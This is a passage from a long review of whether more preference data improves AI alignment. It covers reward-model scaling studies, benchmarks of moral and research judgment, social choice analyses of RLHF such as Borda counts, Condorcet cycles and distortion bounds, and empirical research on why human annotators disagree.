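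To test this, they measured each answer's length and its use of lists, headings and bold text. They then predicted the judges' choices from these features together with the reward model's scores, to control for the judges' taste in formatting. With this adjustment, the 72B model did better than the 7B model on the subjective tests, except on the GPT-4 labels, where it remained slightly behind. More training data still brought no improvement, which Wang and colleagues call an open question.

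The reply therefore supports a benefit from larger models, but not from more data. Style also can't explain the stall on the trained annotators' choices, because adjusting for it made little difference there. The adjustment also depends on a value judgment, since it treats a preference for longer answers as a distortion to remove, even though wanting more detail isn't a mistake.

In another of their experiments, training the reward model on more data appeared to help for much longer under one set of judging instructions than under another. A smaller chat model wrote 256 answers to each request, the reward model picked one, and an AI judge rated the choice. On Arena Hard, whose instructions ask for answers that are helpful, relevant and concise, results kept improving until about 10 million training pairs. On Alpaca Eval, which just asks for the best answer from a human point of view, results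 for the 72B model peaked at 0.6 million.

The stall is also less complete after further training on preferences collected for the purpose. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 7B and 72B models on three such datasets and, among other tests, had them predict Chatbot Arena choices with style controlled. Without forum training, the larger model was ahead by 1.4 to 2.0 percentage points. Starting from the forum-trained model added 0.6 to 1.9 points. The largest dataset (800,000 pairs) gave results about 3 points better than the smallest (7,000 pairs), though the two differ in more than size. The benefit of scale also varied among tasks with checkable answers. The larger model led by 7 to 11 points on knowledge questions, but by at most about a point on one mathematics test, where it was behind in one case.

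Wang and colleagues conclude that progress in subjective areas is "less about scaling pre-training data" than about better ways of collecting and modelling preferences. This is a significant concession, because the team set out to show that preference models scale. But it applies to a narrow case. The study tests whether votes on one question-and-answer site predict other people's choices between AI responses, and those choices are mostly about helpfulness. None of the three subjective tests involves judging whether an action was wrong. The study also does not show how often a second Arena user would have agreed with the first, so an accuracy in the high sixties could be mediocre or close to the limit set by human disagreement.

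### Moral reasoning without a required verdict

*MoReBench*, unlike WorldPM, concerns morals, and it tries to grade the reasoning without favouring a conclusion. As a check, experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 dilemmas. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is not a significant difference. At least for these dilemmas, experts could get similar marks for defending either side.

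On average, models' written reasoning satisfied 81.1% of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice but only 47.9% of those on logic, which cover how an argument connects and weighs competing concerns. In one dilemma, students have come to rely on an AI chess tutor shortly before a tournament. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not mention that this reliance could hurt their play in the tournament, while the smaller GPT-5-mini did.

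The smallest model had the best overall score in three of the five families, and a mid-sized model did in the other two. OpenAI's open model with 20 billion parameters satisfied 54.5% of the logic criteria, while the 120-billion-parameter version satisfied 47.0%. The two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored almost the same, at 64.7% for the 30-billion-parameter model and 65.1% for the 235-billion-parameter one. Scores barely correlated with results on mathematics, coding and general reasoning tests (−0.25 to 0.22), although 14 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

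These results don't clearly show that moral ability stalls with scale, because larger models may leave more of their reasoning unwritten. A mathematics test that graded the written steps instead of the answers might show the same pattern. For many commercial models, the visible text is a generated summary of the original reasoning. Scale AI, whose researchers helped create the benchmark, warns that such summaries can make messy or illogical reasoning look more coherent than it was.

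A smaller part of the benchmark supports Diaz and Madaio's point about metrics more directly, because models' scores depended partly on which moral theory was used. Experts wrote criteria for 150 scenarios, each from the standpoint of one moral theory, and models had to reason within that theory. Models averaged 65.9% on Kantian ethics, which centres on duties, and 64.8% on utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effects on welfare. They averaged 58.0% on virtue ethics, which centres on character, and 56.7% on a theory that derives morality from agreements between self-interested people.

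### Two tests of research judgment

Two studies from 2026 test whether AI models have good judgment about research. Together they allow a comparison between scoring by expert opinion and scoring by results. Neither study concerns moral judgment, but people also find research judgment hard to put into rules.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses expert opinion as the standard. Experienced AI safety researchers rated research proposals written by a model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their ratings. Their preferences agreed an estimated 53% of the time before discussion. After discussion, the estimate was 68% for preferences held with strong confidence. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals whose ratings differ by at least two points out of five, and estimated agreement on these is 77%. Baig and colleagues therefore removed many of the most contested comparisons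 before testing any model.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' preference on only 60% of the pairs. Random guessing would do that well about 4% of the time, and the chance that at least one of many models would do so by luck is higher. Almost every model scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of practical work.

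Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs where the proposals answered different research questions. When both answered the same question, models seemed to put too much weight on how closely each proposal addressed it, which seems to be a specific and perhaps correctable tendency. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong objected that the experts had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the model used little reasoning and had no web search, so perhaps neither's judgments were well considered.

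Models do far better when experiments determine the score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding model, the same for everyone, ran the experiments. The paper defines experimental taste as efficiency, so a researcher who reaches an expert's score with half the experimental computing has twice the expert's taste. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At least two of the 24 recruited experts had tried each task.

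The contrast fits the view that AI improves faster where experiments can test the answer, but the studies differ in other ways too. In TasteVal, a model can try an idea, see it fail and choose a better one, whereas in TASTE it must judge a proposal before anyone has run it. Human experts would presumably find the second task harder too. Neither study isolates scale, because newer models differ from older ones in training methods as well as in size and data. Even when experiments test the answer, the measured rate of progress depends on the metric. Efficiency has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, while the models' final scores on the same tasks have doubled only about every 14.6 months.

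## The case that contested judgments call for a decision rule, not more data

Training WorldPM's reward models on more forum votes eventually stopped improving their predictions of what judges liked. Some researchers would object to the approach even if the predictions were perfect. When people want different things from a chatbot, a developer who trains it on everyone's judgments has to weigh some people's wishes against others'. How to do this is a question for social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions.

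Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, review recent work that applies this theory to language models. They argue that fitting one reward model to conflicting judgments settles tradeoffs between values without showing how. In effect, the developer holds a vote, usually without choosing the voting rule. More data makes the result more certain but doesn't change the rule. The voters may also be unrepresentative. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that if they are a narrow group of contractors, the trained model optimizes "an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences".

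### The voting rule inside a reward model

Most reward models turn score gaps into preferences with the Bradley–Terry model. If r(y) is the score of response y, the probability that an annotator prefers y to another response z is:

P(y over z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t)

Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. Training looks for the scores that minimise the loss, summed over all comparisons:

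L = −Σ ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

This formula doesn't record who made each comparison. If six people prefer one response and four prefer the other, the formula treats their choices the same way as those of one person who picked the first response six times out of ten.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed that when people disagree, scores learned from their preferences rank responses by Borda count. A response's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to another response picked at random. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying mathematics to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking players in tournaments.

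The proof considers one request with a fixed list of possible responses. It assumes that an unlimited number of randomly chosen people compare every pair of responses equally often, and that the model can give each response any score. Let p(y, z) be the share of people who prefer y to z, with p(y, y) set to ½.

1. Take the comparisons between y and z, and write d for r(y) − r(z). Their average loss is −p(y, z) ln σ(d) − (1 − p(y, z)) ln(1 − σ(d)).
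2. The derivative of this loss with respect to d is σ(d) − p(y, z). Raising y's score therefore reduces the loss whenever the model underestimates how many people prefer y.
3. The score r(y) affects y's comparisons with every other response. At the minimum, the derivatives from all these comparisons add up to zero, so Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ p(y, z), where both sums run over every response z. Comparing y with itself adds ½ to each side. The right-hand side is y's Borda count multiplied by the number of responses.
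4. Define f(t) = Σ σ(t − r(z)). Step 3 then becomes f(r(y)) = Σ p(y, z). The function f is the same for every response, and it always rises with t. One response therefore has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

In some cases the loss has no minimum because the best scores would be infinite. Siththaranjan and colleagues solve this by adding a small penalty on large scores, which leaves the order unchanged.

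More data brings a real reward model closer to the assumption of unlimited comparisons, and a larger network brings it closer to the assumption that it can give any score. So in this idealised setting, scale moves the model towards the Borda ranking, whether or not people want it.

Scale may still remove some worse failures. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied rewards that are a weighted sum of fixed features of the response. Such a reward can rank a response below one that every annotator likes less, which the Borda count never does. A more flexible model should have less of this problem, although Halpern and colleagues report that some richer kinds of reward have it too.

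### Three of five prefer blue

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which the Borda count goes against the majority. Five people rank three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Each first place earns two points and each second place earns one.

| Colour | From the two red supporters | From the three blue supporters | Total |
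|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Blue | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Green | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Red wins, although three of the five people like blue best. Blue would also beat each of the other colours in a head-to-head vote, which makes it the Condorcet winner. The equations in step 3 give red a score 0.31 higher than blue's, so the reward model predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, when 40% actually do.

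More data makes this error more likely. Suppose a developer asks randomly chosen members of a large population that splits in the same proportions to compare the colours. With 10 comparisons of each pair, red gets the higher score in about 66% of samples. With 100 it does so in 96%, and with 1,000 in practically all.

Reinforcement learning can then turn a small gap in scores into a large gap in how often the model gives each response. In theory, it multiplies the probability of each response y by e^(k·r(y)), where r(y) is the response's score and k sets how strongly the developer optimises for reward. If the original model names each colour a third of the time, it will say red 51% of the time when k is 1 and 95% of the time when k is 10.

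Red isn't obviously a bad answer, since nobody ranks it last, while two people rank blue last. A developer might reasonably prefer a response that most people can accept. Halpern and colleagues note that the usual criticism of the Borda count is that it can favour bland responses over ones that people either love or hate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this may partly explain why some models feel like "the safe average", along with any deliberate safety training.

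Green's influence is harder to defend. With only red and blue as options, blue would win by three votes to two. Adding green makes red win, although everyone prefers red to green and nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. Voters can also gain by lying under the Borda count, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the three blue supporters pretended to prefer green to red, red would fall to 4 points and green would rise to 5, so blue would win with 6.

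### Majority labels and near-duplicates

A developer can change the winner with a step that looks like routine data cleaning. Suppose several people judge each pair and the developer keeps only the majority label. Every share p(y, z) then becomes 0 or 1, and a response's Borda total becomes the number of head-to-head votes it wins. Ranking by this number is the Copeland rule. Blue wins two votes, red wins one and green wins none, so blue now gets the highest score. The drawback is that a majority of 51% counts as much as one of 99%.

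In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) use this result to explain why RLHF works well in practice despite breaking many rules of good voting. They point out that in most datasets, at most one person judges each pair of responses. The data therefore already consists of zeros and ones, and the reward model gives the highest score to the Condorcet winner if there is one.

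The guarantee applies to the labels the developer collected, which can differ from the population's preferences. In the colour example, suppose one randomly chosen person judges each pair. Red wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, blue wins both of its 36% of the time, and in the remaining 24% each colour wins one. Red comes first more often than blue, even though a majority prefers blue. Collecting more labels for each pair and taking the majority would fix this, but more data helps here only because the developer has first decided that the majority should win.

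Real reward models also learn from many similar requests that different people judged. Training on them probably averages those people's judgments and brings back some of the Borda behaviour, even with one label per pair.

The result also depends on which responses people compare. Suppose the developer adds three more shades of blue to the colour example, and people are evenly divided between the shades. Red beats each shade of blue 40% of the time and always beats green, so its average over five opponents is 52%. The original blue beats red and green 60% of the time and the other shades 50% of the time, so its average is 54%. The original blue now has a higher average than red, although nobody's opinion of either has changed.

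Social choice theorists call such near-duplicates clones. Language models produce them easily because they can write one answer in dozens of ways, and the number of versions alone can change the scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, which gives less weight to responses that have many close neighbours. Someone still has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as neighbours.

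### When majorities go round in a circle

Sometimes no response can beat all the others in a majority vote. In another example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, Ana ranks red first, then blue, then green. Bob ranks green first, then red, then blue, and Carla ranks blue first, then green, then red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle.

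No set of scores can reproduce this cycle of two-thirds majorities. Each majority corresponds to a score gap of ln 2, so the three gaps would have to add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08. But the gaps between any three scores add up to zero around a cycle. The best a reward model can do is give all three colours the same score and predict 50% for every pair. Its loss is then 0.057 nats per comparison above the minimum set by the split itself, however much data it has.

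A larger model doesn't solve the problem either. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, studied reward models that turn each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then score the embedding. They divide the avoidable-looking part of the loss in two:

- Embedding loss comes from treating different responses as if they were the same. It tends to fall as the embedding becomes more detailed.
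- Agreement cost comes from cycles and other patterns that no single set of scores can fit. It tends to rise, because a more detailed embedding distinguishes more responses and so exposes more of these patterns.

In the colour example, an embedding that doesn't distinguish red from green has an embedding loss of 0.057 and no agreement cost. Distinguishing all three colours removes the embedding loss but adds an agreement cost of 0.057, so the total error stays the same.

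Dong and colleagues also report that in experiments, total loss was often lowest with an embedding of intermediate size. This presumably reflects how they fitted the scores, because a model with a larger embedding can always ignore the extra detail. Their theory better supports the narrower conclusion that added detail can't remove the loss caused by a cycle.

A different training method avoids scores. In Nash learning from human feedback, a model plays a game against alternative models, and its payoff is the share of people who prefer its responses. Training looks for a Nash equilibrium, here a mix of responses that wins at least half the time on average against any other mix. Voting theorists call this mix a maximal lottery. It names each colour a third of the time in the three-person cycle and always names blue in the five-person example. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning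 LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that Nash learning finds the Condorcet winner whenever one exists, while RLHF can miss it.

### What win rates leave out

All these rules count how many people prefer one response to another, but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students applying to American colleges. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from low-income families. Training the chatbot on everyone's choices will make it mention the grant less. This saves most users a little time, but a few may never learn how they could afford college.

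Collecting more choices may not reveal the problem. Suppose one response explains the Pell Grant and another explains sports scholarships, and each is worth between 0 and 1 to each student. Each student chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model, picking the first response with probability σ(β × (the first response's value − the second's)). If β is about 4.6, a student who values one response at 1 and the other at 0 chooses the better one 99% of the time. A student who values one response 0.088 more than the other chooses it 60% of the time.

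| School | Share of students | Value of grant response | Value of sports response | How often they choose the grant response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 17% | 1 | 0 | 99% |
| North | 83% | 0 | 0.088 | 40% |
| South | 17% | 0 | 1 | 1% |
| South | 83% | 0.088 | 0 | 60% |

At both schools, students choose the grant response 50% of the time. But at North, the grant response has an average value of 0.17 and the sports response has an average value of 0.07. At South, these figures are reversed. If each student makes one choice, data from the two schools will look identical, no matter how many students take part. A developer who sees only this data can't know which response does more good.

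The information is lost because strong preferences affect choices less per unit of value. When two options differ in value by 0.088, a student chooses the higher-valued one 60% of the time. A difference of 1 is about eleven times as large but raises that probability only to 99%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons. They also show that RLHF does recover it under some conditions. If people's departures from the average value are random and follow the same pattern for every response, the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value. Pooling therefore works well when disagreement behaves like noise, but it can fail when a few people care very strongly about some responses.

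### How much welfare this can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss. They define distortion as the best average value any model could achieve divided by the average value the trained model achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means users could get as little as half the average value that was possible.

They assume that values lie between 0 and 1, that all users have the same β, and that the developer has unlimited comparisons. They consider one request at a time and do not address generalising to new ones. The numbers below for β = 4.6 follow from their formulas, except the last, which comes from an example.

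| Method | Worst-case distortion | When β = 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person and many possible responses | At least (β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β) | At least 2.34 |
| Nash learning | Equal to that minimum | 2.34 |
| RLHF, with no limit on how far training can change the model | At least about β when β is large, and at most the square of the minimum | Between 3.15 and 5.50 |
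| RLHF, with the model held close to its starting point | Can grow exponentially with β | At least about 5 |

The minimum comes from populations like those at North and South, but with many responses that each win half their comparisons. One response is worth much more on average than the others, and no method can find it except by chance.

Nash learning reaches this minimum because its responses win at least half the time on average against any others, including the best ones. The data could understate the value of the best responses, because a unit of value can affect choices more when a preference is weak than when it is as strong as possible. But the effect is at most 2.34 times as large, so the best responses can be worth at most 2.34 times as much as the ones Nash learning produces.

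The exponential result for RLHF depends on the limit developers usually place on how far training can move a model from its starting point. Suppose there are three responses, X, Y and Z, and nearly all the comparisons involve Z. For 4% of users, Y is worth 1 and the others nothing. For the other 96%, Z is worth 1, X is worth 0.22 and Y is worth nothing. Y wins 4.9% of its comparisons with Z, while X wins 4.6%, so Y gets a higher score than X. If the starting model almost never writes Z and the limit prevents it from learning to, RLHF will push it towards Y, even though X is worth about five times as much on average (0.21 against 0.04). In a similar example with β at 10, X can be worth 500 times as much as Y.

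Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, show that this failure comes from a mismatch between the responses people compare and the responses the starting model writes, such as the excess of Z in the example, and isn't inherent in RLHF. (Haghtalab is an author of both papers.) They analyse a version of RLHF that limits extreme scores. In a representative case, its distortion grows roughly in proportion to β times the size of the mismatch, with the mismatch measured on a logarithmic scale. With no mismatch, the distortion is at most a constant multiple of β, and no method can improve on that except by lowering the constant. In their summary for non-specialists, they call the loss "relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme".

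This is a strong reply to the exponential result. In the standard procedure that Xiao and colleagues describe, the starting model writes the responses that people compare, so the mismatch should be small. The mismatch could grow if a developer reuses comparisons collected for an older model. But the reply doesn't remove the minimum loss that affects every method, and it rests on the assumption that the aim is to maximise average value.

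### Asking each person more than once

A different kind of data can help where more of the same kind can't. Suppose everyone in one population is indifferent between two responses, while another population is evenly divided between strong preferences for one and for the other. If each person chooses once, both populations will split 50–50. If each person chooses twice, independently, their two answers will match 50% of the time in the indifferent population and 98% of the time in the divided one. Even a billion single answers couldn't distinguish the populations, but two answers from each of a hundred people would be enough.

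The difference matters to a developer who wants to avoid responses that please some people at others' expense. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but a rule that multiplies people's values together would favour the first, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. To apply such a rule, the developer needs to know how values vary between people, which single comparisons don't reveal.

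Halpern and colleagues cite work by Chidambaram and colleagues and by Ge and colleagues showing that two comparisons per person can be enough to learn which types of people make up a population and in what proportions. This holds under some conditions, including that the value of a response to each person depends in a simple way on known features of the response. A developer can then use this information to apply whichever decision rule they choose.

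It matters which comparisons people make. Asking students about the same two responses twice wouldn't distinguish North from South, because at both schools 30% would choose the grant response both times and 30% would choose the sports response both times. Asking three times would, because at North 22% would choose the grant response every time and 18% the sports response, and at South the reverse. But this assumes that students decide afresh each time, and many would remember their earlier answer. Comparisons between different responses don't have this problem.

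The training method must also use the extra information. Gölz and colleagues show that the minimum distortion of 2.34 still applies to RLHF and Nash learning when each person makes several comparisons, because both methods use only the pooled win rates. A developer has to track which answers came from the same person and use a method that analyses them together. Other data could also help. Halpern and colleagues mention asking people to pick the best of three responses, and recording how long they take to decide, which can indicate how strongly they feel.

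### Who chooses the rule

Once developers know that they are holding a vote, they still have to agree on a rule, and social choice theory shows why this is hard. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies two famous impossibility theorems to RLHF. Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings into a single ranking can satisfy all of these conditions:

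- It works for any set of individual rankings.
- It ranks one option above another if everyone does.
- Its ranking of two options doesn't depend on what people think of a third.
- No one person always gets their way.

Amartya Sen proved a related result about personal freedom. No rule for group decisions can work for every set of individual preferences, respect unanimous ones, and guarantee at least two people the final say over some private matter of their own.

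These theorems need some adaptation before they apply to language models. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) argue that RLHF differs from an election in ways that affect what the classic results mean for it. For instance, an election has a short list of candidates, while a language model can write an almost unlimited number of responses, most of which nobody has judged. A model can also give different answers to the same question, which Arrow's theorem doesn't allow for. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a proof that maximal lotteries are the only randomized rule that satisfies versions of Arrow's main conditions, and they recommend Nash learning for that reason.

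But a maximal lottery can ignore a large minority. In the five-person example it always picks blue, which two of the five people like least. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes giving groups influence in proportion to their size. Its method can't also guarantee that the result follows the majority's ranking, except at an extreme setting. Xiao and colleagues suggest a similar standard of fairness between groups and show that RLHF doesn't meet it.

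If the only options are to remove or keep the comment that six of ten annotators called toxic, the Borda count, the Copeland rule and Nash learning all remove it. A proportional rule would remove about 60% of such comments, and so treat similar comments differently. A rule based on average value would require knowing how much the comment harms the people it insults and how much its removal matters to everyone else. Collecting more votes on the comment would not show which of these rules is right.

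Developers can sometimes avoid the choice by giving different users different answers. This suits a chatbot that offers advice, although Halpern and colleagues warn that it could reinforce people's existing views. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists personalisation among several ways to make the aggregation rule more explicit, along with Nash learning and a method that aims to do as well as possible for the worst-served group, and notes that some of this work is not yet settled practice. Personalisation works only where people can have different outcomes, so it can't be used for a comment section that looks the same to everyone.

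## Is the disagreement error or real difference of opinion?

Much of the dispute about scale depends on why annotators disagree. Suppose six of ten annotators call a comment toxic. If the other four misread it, collecting more labels would outweigh their mistakes and give a model a better target to learn. But if they understood the comment and simply don't find it toxic, more labels will only measure more precisely how many people share their view.

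### What more votes can do

The classic argument for collecting more votes is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose each judge has a 70% chance of giving the correct answer, and the judges err independently. A majority vote among three judges is then correct 78% of the time, among eleven 92%, and among 101 almost always. But if a misleading question lowers each judge's chance to 40%, adding judges makes the majority less accurate. A majority vote among eleven is then correct 25% of the time, and among 101 only 2%. Extra judges also help much less if they tend to make the same mistakes.

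Suppose there is no correct answer, and 60% of a population would call a comment toxic. The share who call it toxic in a random sample of eleven people will typically be off by about 15 percentage points, and in a sample of 1,100 by about 1.5. With enough people, the majority will choose "toxic" as reliably as Condorcet's judges choose the truth, so a stable majority is not evidence that its answer is correct.

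In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for judges whose reliability is unknown. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat it as the founding model of research on annotators' errors, and Skorski and Landowska used a version of it to rank language models against people. The method works in four steps:

1. Guess the true label of each item, for example by majority vote.
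2. Use these guesses to estimate how often each annotator gives each answer when a given label is true.
3. Recalculate the probability of each label, giving more weight to the more reliable annotators.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

This can do much better than counting votes. If both labels are equally common, one annotator who is right 90% of the time slightly outweighs five who are each right 60% of the time, because the odds are 9 to 1 for the first annotator's label and 7.6 to 1 for the label the other five chose.

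But because the method treats all disagreement as error, it will assign a true label even where people just have different standards, and that label will depend on who is on the panel. Suppose six of ten annotators always call insults to a religion toxic and the other four never do. Starting from the majority vote, the method will label the insults toxic and estimate that the four miss a lot of toxic comments. If instead four annotators always call them toxic and six never do, it will label the same insults harmless and count the four's toxic labels as false alarms.

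### Splits over what a sentence implies

Some of the best evidence on why annotators disagree comes from natural language inference, a task in which they read one sentence and decide whether a second follows from it, contradicts it, or does neither. The task has little to do with values, so one might expect most disagreement to be error.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, showed each of 500 sentence pairs to 50 people, who used a slider to rate how likely the second sentence was to be true given the first. After removing unreliable raters and unusable answers, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. They reasoned that if people were reporting the same answer with some noise, the ratings for a pair would form a single bell curve. For each pair, they fitted one model with a single curve and another that could use several,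 then tested both on ten held-out ratings.

Most pairs needed only one curve. But for 20% of pairs, a second curve had more than a fifth of the weight, and the extra curves generally helped to predict the held-back ratings. People disagreed, for instance, about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful. The one-fifth cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and a single peak doesn't rule out milder differences of opinion. Still, the result suggests that error around a shared answer describes most of these pairs well but a sizeable minority poorly.

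Missing context didn't explain the disagreement either. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also gave people either two words, two sentences, or a paragraph followed by a sentence. The average variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56 as people saw more text. Longer passages are more tiring to read, which could add random noise, but such noise shouldn't create separate clusters of answers, and clusters were more common with sentences and paragraphs than with single words.

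In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) built ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 new labels for each of more than 4,600 items. For two of its three parts, they chose items on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. The new majority label differed from the old one on 25% of the items in one of these parts and 32% in the other.

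Two of their examples show how differently a three-to-two split can turn out when more people label the same item. Three of the five original annotators thought that a woman wearing headphones must be listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new annotators said that this didn't follow. Three of the five also thought that a person gliding under a huge parachute was "falling to safety", and the new annotators split 50–50. The extra labels corrected a misleading result in the first example and showed that there was no majority in the second.

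Carelessness probably doesn't explain the even split. To work on these two parts of the dataset, annotators had to pass a test of five easy items, which about 40% failed. Nie and colleagues also kept adding items with near-unanimous answers and blocked people who got too many of them wrong. Accuracy on these items levelled off at around 92%. People this accurate on easy items wouldn't split evenly on a harder one through inattention alone, though they might if it were confusing.

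### Do annotators stand by their answers?

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) looked for errors more directly, by asking annotators to review their own work. Four annotators labelled 500 ChaosNLI items and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label they chose. At least a month later, they read all 1,933 explanations with names removed and judged whether each made sense for its label.

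The annotators upheld 88.6% of their own explanations. Their agreement was initially 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.50 when Weber-Genzel and colleagues kept only labels upheld by the annotator who gave them, and to 0.69 when they kept only labels that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. The 0.69 is partly a result of the method, because removing labels that most of the other annotators reject is bound to increase agreement.

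There was a good deal of error, since on 38% of the items at least one label lost the support of everyone who had given it. But after the annotators withdrew their own mistakes, an item still had 1.5 different labels on average, down from 1.76. The annotators also saw one another's explanations, so the study measures what people think after reading other arguments, not whether they would give the same answer again on their own.

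It is not always clear what counts as a mistake. In one item, annotators read that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents" and had to judge whether preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator labeled the $5 price a contradiction and later rejected that label, but two colleagues thought the explanation for it made sense.

Disagreement that persists when more people are asked can still be error, because many people may find the same thing hard to see. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) reports an inference task on which annotators disagreed even though only one label was typically correct. It attributes the disagreement to the difficulty of imagining a scenario other than the obvious one.

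### Toxicity and people's beliefs

If disagreement about toxicity came mostly from carelessness, it would have little to do with annotators' beliefs. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Annotators with Attitudes* by asking 641 Americans to rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five expressed anti-Black views, five were harmless posts in African American English, and five contained swear words. Participants also answered questions about their politics, identity and attitudes.

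Participants' ratings of the anti-Black posts varied with their beliefs. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate the posts as less racist. The correlation with their average rating was −0.57, so the scale accounts for about a third of the variation in these averages. Participants who believed that hate speech is harmful tended to give higher racism ratings (0.53), and more conservative participants tended to give lower ones (−0.44). Race mattered less. Black participants rated the posts slightly more offensive than white participants did, at 3.85 against 3.59 out of 5, but the two groups' racism ratings didn't differ significantly.

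Conservative participants and those with high scores for racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less toxic than others did, but were more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. They had a different view of which posts were toxic, since a general tendency to be strict or lenient can't explain both results.

These correlations probably overstate how well beliefs predict an ordinary label. Sap and colleagues chose posts to bring out differences over race, and they averaged each person's ratings over several posts, which reduces noise. In a second study, 173 people rated a larger set of 571 posts, six people per post. People with more racist beliefs still gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, but politics no longer had a significant effect on those ratings.

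A sincere and stable opinion can also be a bad one. One of the posts dismissed anti-Black racism because Italians had once been treated similarly. An annotator who denies that racial inequality exists may consistently rate this post as harmless. Collecting more labels won't change that rating, but a platform doesn't have to give it the same weight as other ratings.

### Differences between countries and within groups

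People's views of what is offensive also vary between countries. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions and asked each to rate 40 English-language comments. At least three people in every region rated each of the 4,554 comments. One commenter asked whether growing American support for adultery, abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. Most raters in the Arab, Indian, Latin American and North American samples found the comment offensive, while most in the other four regions did not.

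Yet people from the same region didn't agree much with one another. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance, agreement within regions ranged from 0.09 to 0.14, while agreement between a region's members and everyone else ranged from 0.09 to 0.11. For North America, the figures were 0.14 and 0.11. Region therefore made a measurable difference, but most of the disagreement was between people from the same region.

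Grouping people by their moral values didn't consistently produce more agreement than grouping them by region. Davani and colleagues used a questionnaire to sort participants into six clusters by their values. Agreement within these clusters ranged from 0.07 to 0.18, extending both above and below the range for regions.

All these figures are low partly because of how the researchers chose the comments. Half came from an older dataset whose annotators had probably disagreed about them. Another 40% mentioned groups defined by gender, sexuality or religion, and participants disagreed about these even more. Davani and colleagues removed anyone who rated an obviously inoffensive test comment as offensive. This should have caught many careless participants, but not people who misunderstood slang or a reference to American politics.

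Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Beyond Demographics* by trying to predict individual labels. They trained a language model on about 148,000 ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment by 2,614 annotators in the United States. Telling the model an annotator's age, gender, race and education barely helped it predict the ratings of people it had not seen in training. For people it had seen, an identification number helped much more than demographic details. The details mainly helped with annotators who had a unique combination of traits, which the model could use to identify them. The paper also cites Hu and Collier, who found that annotators' characteristics alone explained less than 10% of the variance in labels in several datasets.

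The success of the identification numbers is evidence against pure carelessness, since random slips would not be predictable from a person's earlier answers. It is weaker evidence of differing opinions, because the model may have learned only that some people use the top of the scale more often. However, *Who and What?* (2026) suggests that individual reactions to particular items may drive variation more than either annotators' characteristics or the items alone.

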